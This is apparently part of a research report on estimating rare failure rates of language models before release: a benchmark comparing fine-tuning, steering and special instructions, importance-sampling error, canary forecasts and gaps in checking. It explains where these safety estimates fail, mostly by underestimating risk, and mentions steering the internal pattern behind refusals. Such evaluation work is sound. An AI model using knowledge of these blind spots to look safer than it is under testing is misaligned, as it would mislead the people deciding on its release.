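In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues compared ways of building altered models on the same tasks. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. From these they chose 21 tasks, each based on a behaviour with a known rate between one in 100,000 and one in ten. The behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or including a Chinese character, are simple enough for a computer to check exactly.

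The baseline was simple fine-tuning, which trains a copy of the original model on real examples of the behaviour collected from that model. None of five earlier training methods clearly beat it with the same compute. Special instructions and steering needed less compute, but their results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and fine-tuning caught up after about a million. Steering, which Angell and colleagues used, made the behaviour common enough on only 12 of the 21 tasks. It may work better for harmful requests because a single internal pattern largely controls whether a model refuses.

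Xun and colleagues also used the altered models to estimate the known rates from 960 responses each. The best methods based on special instructions were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Fine-tuning was wrong by a factor of four with its largest budget, about 4 million model runs. Blending in the original model reduced the error to a factor of just over three.

Simple counting would have done better. About 3 million of those runs went into finding examples for fine-tuning. Even on the rarest task, 3 million ordinary responses contain about 30 examples of the behaviour, enough to estimate its rate with a relative standard error of 18%. Fine-tuning might be worthwhile for rarer behaviours, but finding the examples would then take even more runs.

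The errors were also mostly underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is. When an altered model matched the original's own examples well enough for 960 responses to suffice, the median estimate was only 7% too low. Estimates from the other altered models were mostly too low, and the error grew as the match worsened. In a few tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the methods that use less compute still matched the originals poorly.

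### What the estimates mean for a release

Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on given queries, but a release decision depends on how often it will fail on the queries that users send. Suppose users ask a certain question in one in 1,000 of the example service's conversations, and the model fails on its usual wording once in a million times. If one in 1,000 of the people who ask it use a wording on which the model fails 19% of the time, that wording will cause about two failures a day, compared with one every 100 days from the usual wording. The operator can learn how common each wording is only from real traffic.

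A canary can supply the traffic needed for such a forecast. The full service handles 100 times as many conversations as a 1% canary, and Jones and colleagues' most successful forecasts extended over the same ratio. An operator could therefore measure the elicitation probabilities of one day's canary conversations and forecast the failures in a day at full release, even if the canary had none. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment as an early warning. The forecast would not account for uses and attacks that begin after release, and they did not test how well their method works under such changes.

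The tester also has to define the failure in advance, because making a failure more common, or scoring how close a query comes to it, requires a way to recognise it. Canary users, by contrast, can report a problem that nobody expected, and Deployment Simulation includes an audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. A low estimated rate for one failure provides no evidence about failures the tester did not consider.

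Importance sampling is also vulnerable to false flags. In the earlier example with the good altered model, half of the 1,000 answers are harmless, and each has a weight of about 2. If the detector wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises from one in a million to about 2,000 in a million. A reviewer can find the mistake quickly because the answer's weight is a million times that of a real failure in this example. But the reviewer has to read the answer before discarding it, because a real failure that the altered model rarely produces can also have a large weight.

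Finally, researchers have checked the estimates only where they could find the true rate another way.

| Study | Lowest rate checked | How the researchers found the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers to each query |
| Xun and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | 50 million answers to each prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | about 1 in a billion | word probabilities, for word events only |

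Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases and the results agreed, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. No published check covers answers that are both dangerous and as rare as one in a million. An operator can still use the estimates to choose which queries to replay many times, because a wrong estimate there wastes computation but does not by itself release a dangerous version.
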